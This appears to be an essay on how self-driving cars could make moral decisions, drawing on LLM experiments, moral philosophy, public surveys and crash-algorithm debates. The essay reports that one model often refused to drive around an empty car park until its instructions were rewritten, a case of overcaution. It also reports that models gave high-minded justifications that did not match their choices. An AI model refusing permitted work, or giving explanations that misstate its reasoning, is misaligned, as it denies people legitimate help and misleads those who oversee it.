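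Larger models were closer to the human answers, but only slightly. The distance $D$ shrinks with the number of parameters $S$ roughly as

$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

so a model ten times as large is about 21% closer, and halving the distance takes about a thousand times as many parameters. Size explains about half of the variation between models. (Companies don't disclose the size of some models, so Takemoto had to use published estimates for them.)

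This is a problem for cars, because the models fast enough for the control loop are small. LAD has 0.6 billion parameters, and the formula predicts that a model of that size will be twice as far from the human answers as one with 600 billion. Models that reasoned at length agreed with people more, and the extra reasoning helped small models most, but a small model in a car doesn't have time for it.

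Takemoto's distance is useful for predicting whether a model's choices would surprise people, but it can't show whether those choices are right. Some of the nine factors involve distinctions by age, sex, or physical constitution, which the German Ethics Commission prohibits. To match the survey perfectly, a model would have to reproduce people's preferences about those factors. A model that ignored them would be further from the human answers but closer to German law.

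### Whether the explanations match the choices

A car that explains itself would be easier to trust if its explanations matched what it did. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models six classic moral dilemmas and collected more than 600 answers. The dilemmas included the trolley problem, but none were about driving. Other language models graded the answers on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which range from avoiding punishment to following universal principles.

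The graders put 86% of the models' answers in the top two stages, compared with only about 20% of human answers. Each model also reasoned at nearly the same stage whatever the dilemma. Kasat and colleagues suspect that the models have learned to sound like mature moral reasoners without reasoning that way, which they call "moral ventriloquism". The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since a person who applied the same principles to every dilemma would also get consistent grades.

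The models' choices mostly fitted their stated reasons, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models regularly gave high-minded justifications for choices that the graders placed at a lower stage of Kohlberg's scale of moral reasoning. The gap was largest in certain mid-sized models and smallest in large ones trained for reasoning. Part of the gap may come from the method, because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons rather than actions, and people can defend the same action with reasons from several stages.

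NVIDIA found a related mismatch in driving, between a model's explanation and the path it planned. Rewarding Alpamayo-R1 when the two matched improved their consistency by 37%. This makes the explanation a better guide to what the car will do, but it doesn't prove that the explanation causes the car's behavior, since a model could learn to produce matching text and paths from the same hidden calculation.

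A model's moral judgement can also depend on how somebody asks for it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that small changes of wording had little effect on verdicts about everyday dilemmas. With the same facts, changing the point of view or asking for the verdict before the explanation instead of after it changed how the models assigned blame. These changes occurred mostly in borderline cases, which are likely to include dilemmas on the road.

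In both driving experiments with larger models, changing the instructions changed what the model did. Qiu and Schotten's model chose a future other than the one the formula ranked highest 10.4% of the time, and 87% of the time after they told it to treat futures with misbehaving drivers and hazards as equally worth considering. GPT-6 Astra often refused to drive the Corolla around an empty car park until Ramabadran and colleagues rewrote their instructions. Yet in a separate test that they cite, it refused only two of 100 harmful instructions to a robot arm. So even when a model seems to be judging for itself on the road, the person who wrote its instructions may have largely determined its decision.

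### Driving with philosophical texts

Designers can give a model values instead of relying on those it learned in training. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) took values from 131 Confucian and related classics. A language model extracted keywords, which the researchers reduced to ten principles, including benevolence, moderation, courage and propriety. They selected 135 simulated highway scenes and had a model explain what to do in each according to the principles. One of the researchers, who has a doctorate in Chinese philosophy, reviewed and corrected the explanations.

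As the car drives, the system finds the three stored scenes most similar to the current one and passes them to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model, which chooses an action. Bi and colleagues ran 200 simulations at each of three traffic levels and counted a run as successful if the car completed 30 decisions without a collision. They also replaced or removed the Confucian material to measure its effect.

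| Guidance given to the model | Lightest traffic | Middle | Densest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with Confucian principles | 93% | 86% | 72% |
| The same scenes without principles | 85.5% | 77% | 67% |
| Scenes with traffic safety rules | 88% | 72% | 44% |
| Scenes plus an instruction to be cautious | 93% | 76% | 55% |
| No stored scenes | 84% | 70% | 57% |

The principles seem to have helped, although in the densest traffic the five-point gain over the same scenes without them could be chance. With the principles, the car also drove more slowly relative to the surrounding traffic. Caution alone doesn't explain the gain, because the version instructed to be cautious drove even more slowly and crashed more often in the two denser settings.

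The result concerns collision avoidance and doesn't show that the model became a better moral judge, because none of the runs posed a dilemma about whom to hit. The system's design also makes it a weak test of the model's moral judgment, since people chose the principles and corrected the examples before the car drove anywhere. The system finds similar scenes using only the positions and speeds of the surrounding vehicles, so it would retrieve the same three examples whether the vehicle alongside was an empty van or a full school bus.

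## Whether moral judgement can be written down or learned beforehand

The Confucian car had little moral guidance to draw on, and an engineer would expect it to work better with more. Some philosophers think no amount would be enough, because no finite set of rules can contain everything a good person knows about how to act.

### Three arguments against a moral code

The philosopher McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, begins with a kind person. She doesn't simply avoid upsetting people, because sometimes somebody has a right that matters more than another person's feelings, and she has to notice that too. McDowell concludes that nobody can fully have one virtue without the rest. A good person has a single sensitivity to what each situation requires, and he doesn't think anyone could write it down:

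1. If people could codify a moral outlook, they could apply the code mechanically and always get the answer that the outlook supports.
2. However carefully they draw up the code, cases will turn up in which the mechanical answer strikes them as wrong, even though they haven't changed their minds about anything.
3. So people can't codify a moral outlook.

A decent driver would probably see how to make way for an ambulance in each situation, but would have trouble writing down all the rules beforehand. Suppose engineers program a car to pull over and stop when an ambulance comes up behind it. On a narrow street lined with parked cars, stopping would block the ambulance, so they add an exception that lets the car drive on to the next gap. They need another exception for when the car is first in line at a red light and can make room only by creeping over the stop line. But creeping forward could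 be dangerous if somebody is kneeling on the crossing beside an injured cyclist, who may be the reason the ambulance is coming.

McDowell expects resistance because people tend to assume that anyone who behaves consistently must be following a rule that somebody could state. He borrows a counterexample from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add 2 and writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, convinced that he is doing the same as before. Nothing he wrote earlier ruled this out. People nearly always continue with 1002 because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. Children learn moral concepts from a few examples and some talk about them, and McDowell thinks this would be no easier to explain if they were guessing a universal formula.

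McDowell's account also conflicts with how most trajectory planners work. He holds that when a brave person has reason to stand firm, the danger stops counting as a reason to run away at all, rather than being outweighed. By the same reasoning, a good driver who sees a child in the road doesn't weigh being late against the child's life. A planner that adds up penalties always counts the delay, even if only slightly. A rulebook comes closer, since a lower rule counts only when the higher ones tie, but its designers have to rank the rules beforehand. McDowell denies that anyone could do this for every situation that might arise.

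Jonathan Dancy defends a more radical position, particularism, on which sound moral thinking doesn't depend on having principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, its core is the holism of reasons. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that swaps red and blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy thinks moral reasons behave in the same way:

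1. A moral principle picks out a feature that counts the same way wherever it occurs.
2. A feature that counts for an act in one case can count against it in another, or make no difference.
3. So moral judgement doesn't depend on a supply of such principles.

Suppose a pedestrian waves at a car. If she is standing at the kerb and waving it through, the wave is a reason to drive on. If she is three years old and saying hello, it is not a reason either way. If she is waving both arms because the bridge behind her has collapsed, it is a reason to stop.

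Dancy's argument applies to scores as well as fixed rules. He distinguishes absolute principles, which determine whether an act is right or wrong, from contributory ones, which determine only whether a feature makes the act better or worse. "Never enter an occupied crosswalk" is absolute. A term in a planner's cost function is contributory, because it always adds the same kind of penalty but other terms can outweigh it. If holism is true, engineers can't be sure that a term has even the right sign in every situation.

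Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser applied these views to machines. Their argument, as Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) reconstructs it, is short:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, because people program machines with step-by-step instructions.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So machines can't exercise moral judgement.

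On this view, the car in front of the ambulance can work through its list of exceptions but can't judge that the list doesn't cover its situation. Purves and his co-authors were writing about autonomous weapons and wanted objections that wouldn't also count against driverless cars. But neither premise of this argument mentions weapons, so it applies to driverless cars too.

### What the arguments prove about a car

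Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't follow that the car should stay off the road. Purves and his co-authors distinguish empirical mistakes, such as failing to detect somebody, from practical mistakes, such as reacting too late, and from moral mistakes. Uber's car in Tempe made empirical and practical mistakes, while a car that steers into the motorcyclist with the helmet makes a moral one. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. It would be strange to prefer the soldier just because he has moral judgement, and pedestrians could say the same about human drivers. So the argument threatens a strong consequence check, in which the car finds new moral considerations by itself, but not a weak one, which only has to behave acceptably.

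The second premise is also open to doubt. One reply is to write the exceptions into the principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of changing "killing is wrong" to "killing is wrong except in self-defence". Most philosophers on both sides also accept that two situations can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way. If so, a huge table of situations and right answers must exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), particularists reply that such a table isn't a principle, because it is full of irrelevant details and explains nothing.

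A car needs only the right answers, so it wouldn't matter much if a table listed them without explanation, but nobody could fill in such a table. With just 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is dark or whether the person ahead is a child, there are about a billion combinations. A panel that settled one every minute, day and night, would need about 2,000 years. The engineers would also have to know that those were the right 30 features.

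Dancy's argument has a different weakness. The pedestrian's wave counts differently in the three cases because its meaning changes, but the underlying reason, that driving on might kill somebody, seems to count the same way in each. This is consistent with holism, which requires only that a reason *could* count differently in another case. Berker (2007) raises a deeper objection to particularists, who deny that anyone can state in finite terms when a feature gives a reason, or spell out how reasons combine into a verdict. Berker argues that denying both leaves them with no coherent idea of what a reason for action is.

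### The almanac and the two levels

An older reply, from Mill's *Utilitarianism*, grants the critics most of what they want. Mill was answering the objection that nobody has time before acting to calculate the effects on general happiness. He said that humanity had had its whole past to work them out. He compared this to sailors, who use a Nautical Almanac that astronomers have calculated beforehand rather than working out the positions of the stars during a voyage. Similarly, people go through life with their minds made up on most common questions of right and wrong. Mill agreed that such rules have exceptions, which he blamed on the complexity of human affairs. When two rules conflict, he would go back to the basic principle of happiness.

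Philosophers distinguish between a standard, which explains why acts are right, and a guide, which people follow from day to day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the distinction to investing, where "buy low and sell high" explains what success is but "have a diversified portfolio" is much better advice.

In the 1980s, R. M. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the everyday level, people follow fairly simple rules that they have learned so well that breaking them feels wrong. At the critical level, with time and good information, they work out which rules would have the best results if people generally followed them, and what to do when rules clash. Hare thought that a being with unlimited knowledge and no weaknesses could do without the everyday level, but that people need it because they miscalculate and make excuses for themselves when they are in a hurry.

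For a self-driving car, Hare's critical level of thinking happens at design time, when people at the company, and perhaps regulators, have months to compare rules and thousands of simulated crashes to study. The car then follows the rules they choose. There is a good reply to the complaint that such a car merely obeys decisions made long ago, since on Hare's view a sensible person in an emergency does much the same. Deliberating in advance has limits, however, just as a nautical almanac tells a sailor where Venus will be but not that there is a fishing boat ahead.

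A self-driving car's designers might never have thought of the pedestrian who waves to warn drivers about the collapsed bridge. If the car's rule for passing a person standing in the road is to slow down, leave plenty of room and go round, it would follow that rule and drive off the edge. The designers' values were fine, because they had put lives far above delay, but the car didn't know why she was waving. Better perception, or a language model that recognised the gesture, would have been enough to prevent the crash, so this case doesn't count against Mill's view.

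Suppose the car comes to a junction as a funeral procession is crossing it, with gaps of a few car lengths between the vehicles. The designers' list of bad outcomes covers injury, damage, delay and breaking the law, and no local law gives the procession priority. The car therefore pulls into a safe gap in the procession. Better forecasting would not reveal a problem, because the list leaves out respect for the mourners.

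On Hare's scheme, people repair this at the critical level. The family complains, and the next software update includes a rule about funerals. Correcting the rules afterwards is tolerable when the first mistake is only rude, but much less so when it kills someone. Unlike the car in this example, a human driver can also move up to the critical level while driving. The car could contact a remote operator, but only if it detected some sign that the situation might need a decision.

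### Whether traffic is narrow enough for rules

An engineer might object that funerals are irrelevant here, because McDowell was writing about an adult's whole moral outlook and a car needs only a small part of one. A car can steer, brake, accelerate and signal. Traffic law already covers most of what it does, and nuTonomy's engineers thought a couple of hundred rules would cover all of it.

Some philosophers think even emergencies are simple. According to Krügel's doctoral thesis, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), Davnall holds that emergency braking is always the best action in an unavoidable crash. Himmelreich adds that a car with enough control to choose whom to hit can usually avoid hitting anyone. Davnall's claim is too strong, because swerving sometimes works when braking can't, but both points are close to right for most crashes.

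The objection is less convincing about what happens around the car, because almost anything may affect which of the car's few possible actions is right. Krügel mentions a Waymo that drove on the wrong side of the road for almost half a minute to get past people on unicycles and scooters. McDowell treated virtue as one sensitivity because any combination of morally important circumstances can occur, and people give birth, hold protests and collapse on roads.

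Still, the objection works fairly well for the last second before a crash, when most of what matters is who is likely to be hurt and how badly. Many of the cases that a list of rules can't handle, like the ambulance at the red light and the funeral, leave enough time to consult a person.

### Spreading the bet over several theories

Designers who can't decide between moral theories could program the car to use more than one. Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim proposed in 2017 that engineers treat the disagreement as a form of uncertainty. The engineers would give each theory a credence, the probability that it is correct, and the car would take the action with the highest expected moral value.

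Suppose a car can't stop in time. If it stays in its lane it will hit two people, and if it steers aside it will hit one bystander. A consequentialist theory counts the people, so staying has a wrongness of 2 and steering a wrongness of 1. A deontological theory finds nothing wrong with staying, but gives steering into a bystander a wrongness of $w$. If the designers' credence in consequentialism is $c$, the expected wrongness of each action is

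$$\text{stay} = 2c, \qquad \text{steer} = c + (1-c)\,w$$

so the car steers only if $w$ is less than $c/(1-c)$. With a credence of 60%, that limit is 1.5. With 90%, it is 9.

The method has some appeal because it accounts for how much is at stake on each theory. If designers followed only the theory they found most likely, a 51% credence in one theory would lead them to ignore the other 49%. But somebody still has to choose $c$, and it isn't obvious whose credence should count. Choosing $w$, the number of injured people that counts as equal to one violation of a duty, is even harder because neither theory gives that number. If the deontological theory absolutely forbids steering, $w$ is infinite, and the car will never steer, even if the designers give that theory a credence of one in a million. The method can't include particularism, because particularism doesn't supply a score before the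 case arises.

So the weights need their own moral argument. Designers could be uncertain about that argument too, and at some point they have to stop deliberating and pick numbers.

### Goodall's three phases

Designers could instead have the car learn values from people. Goodall compares this to machine translation. Experts spent years trying to write down the rules of language, and programs that learned from examples did much better. If people can't articulate their ethics either, learning might succeed again. He proposes three phases:

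- **Agreed rules.** Developers, lawyers, transportation engineers and ethicists openly agree on principles that hardly anyone disputes, such as that injury is better than death and property damage is better than injury. A safety metric handles closer comparisons, and might start from the value-of-life estimates used in medicine. If the rules conflict or don't cover the situation, the car brakes and evades.
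- **Learning within the rules.** A neural network studies simulations and recordings of crashes and near-crashes. People score the possible actions as more or less ethical, with as much time as they like. The agreed rules stay in place as limits.
- **Explanation.** The system has to express its reasons in ordinary language, so that people can understand and correct them.

Goodall compares the whole process to raising a child, in which parents enforce limits but also encourage the child to think. He wants people to score actions when they have time to think, because a network that copied drivers would learn what people do rather than what they believe is right. For example, a driver might push another car into oncoming traffic to save himself.

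In 2014, Goodall thought the software for the learning phase did not exist yet. Companies have since built systems with a similar structure, such as Waymo's learned model with its checking layer and NVIDIA's Alpamayo with its written explanations. But neither company describes having people score crashes as more or less ethical.

The proposal has a weak point where the phases meet. If the agreed rules always override the network, the network can't correct them in unforeseen cases, which is where McDowell expects rules to fail. If the network may override the rules, they no longer prevent it from learning something monstrous. Goodall chooses the first risk, which seems right for a machine that nobody can yet inspect properly.

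### Asking the public

Somebody has to provide the scores, and the largest attempt to collect them is the Moral Machine, the survey behind Takemoto's tests of language models. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran it online from 2016 to 2020. Each visitor saw 13 pictures of a self-driving car about to crash and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. The software selected the cases from about 26 million possible scenarios, and the outcome of each choice was certain. The answers came from 233 countries and territories. Visitors were volunteers who could play as often as they liked, so they were not a representative sample of any place.

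Krügel reports that three preferences stood out worldwide: saving people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Countries fell into three broad groups. The preference for the young was weaker in an Eastern group and stronger in a Southern one, where the preference for humans over animals was also weaker. A car trained on these answers would therefore need either regional settings or an average that fits no region well.

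Real drivers face risks rather than certainties, and critics suspected that people would judge risks quite differently. To test this, Krügel and Matthias Uhl gave 1,011 Americans one dilemma each. In the ordinary trolley problem, 92% would divert the trolley from five people to one. When the five had a 1% chance of escaping, 91% would. Support fell gradually as that chance rose, and reached 49% when it was 80%.

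The crowd split almost evenly at that point, where a 20% chance of losing five people and the certain loss of one both have an expected toll of one death. The answers followed the same pattern when the researchers replaced the trolley with a self-driving car passing road workers and used risks of 1% or less.

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, then moved from crashes to ordinary driving. They showed people in Germany a self-driving car between two other vehicles and had them slide it left or right in 99 steps. Moving the car closer to either vehicle made a collision with it more likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position made a crash least likely overall.

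People moved away from the middle to give more room to the vehicle with more passengers, by roughly two steps for each extra passenger. They did so even when they imagined sitting in the self-driving car and so accepted a higher risk for themselves. This is surprising because in earlier surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, people approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more pedestrians but didn't want to buy one. Perhaps people are more willing to accept a small risk for the sake of others than certain death. Moving a slider also put them in no real danger.

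Cyclists got slightly more room than a car with one person in it. Their vulnerability can't easily explain this, because every collision in the experiment was fatal for everyone. Only 1,807 of the 4,104 people who started the survey answered both control questions correctly and stayed in the results, so the final group may be less typical of Germany than the original sample.

Krügel and Uhl suggest that imposing a risk might be acceptable if there is a consensus behind it, and that an algorithm trained on a representative sample could help build that consensus. But an average isn't a consensus. If half the participants wanted the car on the far left and half on the far right, the average would be in the middle, where nobody wanted it.

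### Asking the people who build the cars

Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025), in *All things equal*, interviewed 46 experts about two crash scenarios. Of these experts, 33 had worked directly on self-driving vehicles and three were regulators. In the first scenario, a car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the second, a boulder falls in front of the car. Staying on course would kill the car's occupant, while steering onto the pavement would kill a pedestrian there. The interviewers then changed details to see whether the experts' answers would change, for example by adding passengers or putting one pedestrian on the wrong side of the road.

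Seventeen experts appealed to the number of lives. Ten put great weight on obeying the rules of the road, and ten on who was responsible for the risk. Eight wouldn't swerve into the pedestrian on the pavement no matter who was in the car, because the occupant had chosen to travel in it and the pedestrian had not. One of them applied this even to children in the car, because their parents had accepted the risk for them. Another expert called the idea of jaywalking unethical because it takes public space away from people.

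The experts were also unsure of their own views. Thirteen kept their answers in both stories, eight changed both, and eleven wavered without settling on a new position. One engineer opposed programming any exceptions to staying in lane, because "you'll soon run out of lists". This reasoning is close to McDowell's second premise, but the engineer drew the opposite conclusion and wanted the car to keep to the rule.

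These interviews show that a company can't get an agreed set of values by leaving the question to its experts. They don't establish how common each opinion is in the industry, and some people may have changed their minds out of politeness to the interviewer.

### Whether these opinions should count

Harris, one of the critics Krügel discusses, objects to settling questions of life and death by people's gut reactions to short invented stories. Nyholm points out that a survey collects preferences without the arguments for them, and Lundgren points out that the preferences may be racist or otherwise bad. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) makes the related complaint that people who apply trolley problems to self-driving cars misunderstand what philosophers use dilemmas for, which could have catastrophic consequences.

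Krügel replies that survey respondents use the roads, so they should have a say in which risks are acceptable. This justifies consulting them, but not adopting whatever the majority prefers. Surveys can also reveal issues that designers and regulators have neglected. In another study, Krügel, Uhl and Bryn Balcombe found that Americans cared a great deal about whether a car stops, calls the police and records the accident after hitting someone. Most participants assumed that self-driving cars could already do this, but no regulation required it. The survey could reveal this only because the researchers had thought to ask about it.

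Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, gives a more general reason to distrust the answers. Most people would divert the trolley but wouldn't push the man off the bridge, yet they can't find a morally important difference between the two. Optimists keep looking for one, but Königs thinks it more likely that the intuitions aren't responding to anything that matters morally. If people's verdicts turned out to depend on the victims' hair colour, everyone would throw out the verdicts rather than conclude that hair colour is important. He therefore advises people working on self-driving cars to discount intuitions about single cases and rely on more general judgements.

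This advice is almost the reverse of McDowell's. He argues against codes using cases where a rule's answer seems wrong to people, and Königs would ask why they trust that reaction more than the rule. The two views are easier to reconcile in ordinary traffic than in the footbridge case. When a driver creeps over the stop line to make way for an ambulance, people can explain why the rule fails, because it is meant to prevent collisions and the driver isn't about to cause one. That explanation is itself a general judgement. The Moral Machine's dilemmas offer much less support of this kind, and the experiment didn't collect people's reasons for their choices.

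### Whether learning only hides the code

Philosophical Disquisitions replies to Purves and his co-authors that machine learning undermines their first premise, because the programmer tells the machine how to draw conclusions from examples and never states the moral principles. A trained network is still a finite formula, and engineers could print out every number in it, but if that counts as a code, then a human brain might be one too. McDowell denies that people can state their outlook as a set of principles, but he accepts that some physical mechanism could explain why they go on as others expect. So even if he is right, a network might behave well without anyone having codified moral principles.

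Learning doesn't remove the problem of Wittgenstein's pupil, though. A network that agrees with people on a million scored crashes may still judge the next one differently, just as the pupil continued the series differently after 1000. According to McDowell, children usually go on correctly because of their shared human nature and way of life. A driving network has neither, except for whatever it picks up from data that people produced. More examples help with situations like those in the data, but they help little with a funeral if the data includes none.

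People also make easily overlooked moral choices when they set up the learning. They decide which crashes to include, who scores them, what the scorers can see, and how to combine scores that disagree. For example, visitors to the Moral Machine could choose whether the car should spare an old man or a young woman, but couldn't answer that it should have been going slower.

Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, argues that every existing way of programming ethics interprets moral requirements too strictly, too flexibly or too unpredictably. Read strictly, "Don't endanger pedestrians" would keep the car parked, as Asimov's First Law would. If designers let the car decide which dangers are acceptable, it may permit nearly anything. If the car learns the rule's meaning from examples, nobody knows exactly what it will do. Goodall's plan of learning within fixed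 rules can be seen as an attempt to limit all three problems, since the rules don't have to cover every case but still limit what the network can learn.

A learned code is also harder to check for dishonesty. Goodall worries that a manufacturer could train a network to favour the car's passengers, since few people would buy a car that might sacrifice them for a stranger, and that outsiders would discover this only from long-term crash trends. Those trends could take a very long time to emerge. If an unbiased network would protect the passenger in half of all crashes that force such a choice, and a biased one in 55%, investigators would need roughly 800 of these crashes to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

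If regulators could run the network in a simulator, they could stage 800 crashes in an afternoon and vary one detail at a time, such as who is in the car. No court can do that with a real accident. But regulators would have to invent the crashes, so they would find only the biases somebody had thought to look for.

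## Arguments for and against deliberation inside the vehicle

Whether designers write down a car's values or train them into it, they have to decide how the car applies them in an emergency. They can weigh all the consequences beforehand and give the car a simple rule, such as braking in its lane, or they can let it compare outcomes on the road. Nobody knows how to build a check on the strong reading, so the practical dispute is about the weak one.

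### What a check could add

Goodall thinks engineers will never finish adding rules, which is a reason to let the car score outcomes instead. Suppose a mattress slides off a truck on a motorway and the hard shoulder is empty. A planner that scores outcomes can compare braking with moving over, even if no engineer thought about mattresses. But a car with a fallback rule would brake anyway, so scoring helps only if it finds a better option than braking. Scoring can also miss considerations the designers left out. If they forgot about funerals, the scores won't reflect what is wrong with driving through one.

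Another argument is that a car distributes harm anyway, so its designers should do it openly. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, point out that even a car with no programming for unavoidable crashes will react to one somehow, because its general driving controls determine what it does. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, quotes an example by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan that shows how equal death totals can hide different distributions of harm. Two companies sell cars that prevent 80% of road deaths, so 200 people die where 1,000 used to. With the first company's cars, the deaths are split evenly between passengers and pedestrians, while with the second's, 20 passengers and 180 pedestrians die. Most buyers would presumably choose the second company.

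If that company had to enter a value for a pedestrian's life in a harm score, a regulator could ask to see it. Otherwise, the split might show up only in the crash trends that worry Goodall, which emerge slowly.

Even a public harm score would leave some values hidden. Hölzer lists three other ways a car can come to treat people unequally. Sensors have more trouble with small objects, including children. Training data may contain too few examples of some groups, and engineers may test only average accuracy. If a planner gives children and adults equal weight but the software misses 1% of adults and 3% of children, the car will miss children three times as often as adults, even though its published weights look fair.

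A check could also leave a record of the options the car compared and the injuries it expected from each. A court could use this record to find out whether the car had detected the cyclist it hit. *Motional and MIT AI explains self-driving car decisions* (Daws, 2026) describes a related system that lets self-driving cars explain their decisions in real time. A car that simply brakes can also keep a log, but it would not include a comparison of options.

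But the record is only as reliable as the car's forecast. In the Cruise crash, it would have listed a side collision that never happened. Manufacturers also have a reason not to keep such a record, because a file showing that the car predicted it would hit a particular person, and then did, would badly damage their defence in court. So this advantage probably depends on a law requiring companies to keep the record and hand it over.

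### Predictability and verification

Hübner and White think fixed constraints make a car easier to anticipate than an optimiser that makes complicated calculations of harms and benefits. If cars never swerve into the next lane, a motorcyclist can ride beside one without worrying about what is in front of the car. People can also more easily work out afterwards why the car acted as it did.

Predictability is less useful in the last second before a crash. A hard swerve takes about 0.7 seconds, which is less time than most drivers need to react, so even a driver who expected it could do little. Predictability helps earlier, when people decide how close to ride or follow. Designers could give the motorcyclist the same assurance by limiting the check to paths that stay in the lane.

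Courts would also find a rule easier to apply, because a judge can ask whether the car braked when something blocked its lane. If the car used a check instead, the judge may have to decide whether 0.31 was a reasonable estimate of someone's injuries. But courts already judge human drivers by whether they took reasonable care, which isn't a fixed rule.

Verification is a more serious problem. To test a braking rule, engineers have to show that the car detects obstacles and brakes for them. To test a check that weighs consequences, they also have to test its forecasts, its scores and the way it compares options. Bremner and colleagues found such proofs very slow even for a robot choosing between three options. Hölzer adds that testing a system that learns from traffic would require a precise definition of ethically acceptable behaviour, and nobody has found one.

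Engineers can avoid part of this problem by verifying the paths the car can choose from instead of how it chooses. If a separate layer passes only safe paths to the check, even a badly designed check can only choose a safe one. This works well in ordinary traffic but fails in a dilemma, where every path injures somebody and the layer has no safe path to pass on.

### When the forecast is wrong

A car that brakes because of a mistaken forecast usually stops for nothing or hits whatever was already in front of it, while a car that swerves may hit a person who was never in danger. This is Hölzer's main reason for preferring braking. Other road users, including some the car hasn't detected, may also react unexpectedly when it changes course. If it leaves the road, it may lose grip, roll over or hit obstacles that its designers know little about.

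This argument supports a high threshold for swerving more than a ban on it. In the earlier example, swerving was better than braking if the forecast was wrong less than a third of the time. If designers count harm to a person who was not in danger five times as heavily, that limit drops to one time in fifteen. Engineers can measure the error rate, at least in principle, but the factor of five is a moral choice.

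A UN regulation on automated lane keeping takes a similar approach, as Hölzer describes it. The car may swerve only if swerving is at least as safe for everyone as braking, hits nobody in the car's predicted path, and doesn't force a vehicle in the other lane to brake unmanageably hard. Braking is the default, but even this cautious rule includes a small consequence check, because the first condition compares the predicted outcomes of swerving and braking.

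### How planning for a crash differs from diverting a trolley

Much of the debate borrows from the trolley problem, but Nyholm and Smids argued in 2016 that real crashes differ from it in important ways. According to Hübner and White's account of the argument, one person in a trolley case makes a single, simplified choice on the spot and knows exactly what each option will lead to. The story also leaves out most of what determines moral and legal responsibility. By contrast, many parties decide in advance how a car should crash in a wide range of circumstances, and they have to work with probabilities.

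These differences favour deliberation at design time, because planners have time to consult others and the bystander at the switch does not. A car in an emergency has as little time as the bystander and lacks the bystander's certainty. But it has more information than its designers about the particular crash, which is the main reason to have a check inside the vehicle at all.

Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, argues that the comparison is still useful, because working out where it fails helps to show what matters about real crashes. He also recalls a better match for crash software, which Frances Kamm invented in 1996. Someone has to program a self-driving ambulance either to always take dying patients to hospital as fast as possible, even if it hits pedestrians on the way, or never to do so. The programmer is choosing a policy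 for many journeys, without knowing who the patients or the pedestrians will be. (Kamm herself now thinks there are important differences between her example and real self-driving cars.)

Nassim JafariNaimi, whose criticism Nyholm also discusses, argues that real situations are uncertain, that people's own place in them matters, and that the consequences go well beyond the immediate injuries. A principle that resolves a simplified case may therefore fail in a real one. The objection applies to a stored harm score as much as to a stored rule.

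One question from the trolley literature that designers can't avoid is whether the car is more like the trolley's driver or a bystander. In Foot's original version, the driver will kill people whichever track he chooses, so Foot thinks he should kill as few as possible. In Thomson's version, a bystander chooses between letting five people die and killing one, and killing may need a stronger justification.

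Hübner and White think the designers of a crash algorithm are more like the bystander than the driver of the trolley. That seems doubtful, because the designers helped to put the car on the road, whereas the bystander had nothing to do with the runaway trolley. If the designers are more like the driver, Foot's reasoning favours minimising deaths.

### Personal, mandatory or no ethics settings

Some critics object to cars choosing victims at all. According to Nyholm, John Harris finds it highly problematic for a car to "target" some people rather than others, because a machine would then be condemning people to death. Bracanović develops a similar objection by comparing three arrangements: passengers choose their car's ethics setting, the state imposes one setting on every car, or cars have no setting, meaning no programmed rule for choosing one human life over another.

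He rejects personal settings partly because of an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller. Suppose there are two kinds of car, one that minimises total harm and one that protects its own passengers however much it harms others. The invented numbers below give a person's yearly risk of dying in a crash, per 100,000 people.

| | Other cars minimise harm | Other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
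| Own car minimises harm | 4 | 8 |
| Own car protects its passengers | 3 | 6 |

Each person is safer in a car that protects its passengers, whatever everyone else does. But if everybody buys one, everybody's risk is 6, compared with 4 if every car minimised harm. Even people who would gladly accept some risk for others may switch to a car that protects its passengers once they notice others taking advantage of them. Gogoll and Müller therefore want the state to make every car minimise harm.

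Bracanović rejects this too, because he thinks a mandatory setting takes a moral decision away from individuals and treats whoever the car sacrifices merely as a means to save others. He imagines a committee that can freeze time just before a crash and deliberate for as long as it likes. If it chose the victims without asking them, he thinks it would wrong them just as the software would. If he is right, even a strong check would be wrong to choose the victims, and better forecasts and faster computers won't help, because the problem isn't lack of time.

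The claim that swerving uses the person who is hit as a means is hard to accept. A surgeon who kills a healthy visitor for his organs couldn't save the patients without him. But when a car swerves away from three people and hits one, the three would be just as safe if she weren't there.

Hölzer retells an example from Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair that fits the objection better. An empty car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to send a small self-driving car into its path with a passenger inside. Because this plan uses the passenger, a ban on using people as means would forbid it, but the ban would not rule out the ordinary swerve.

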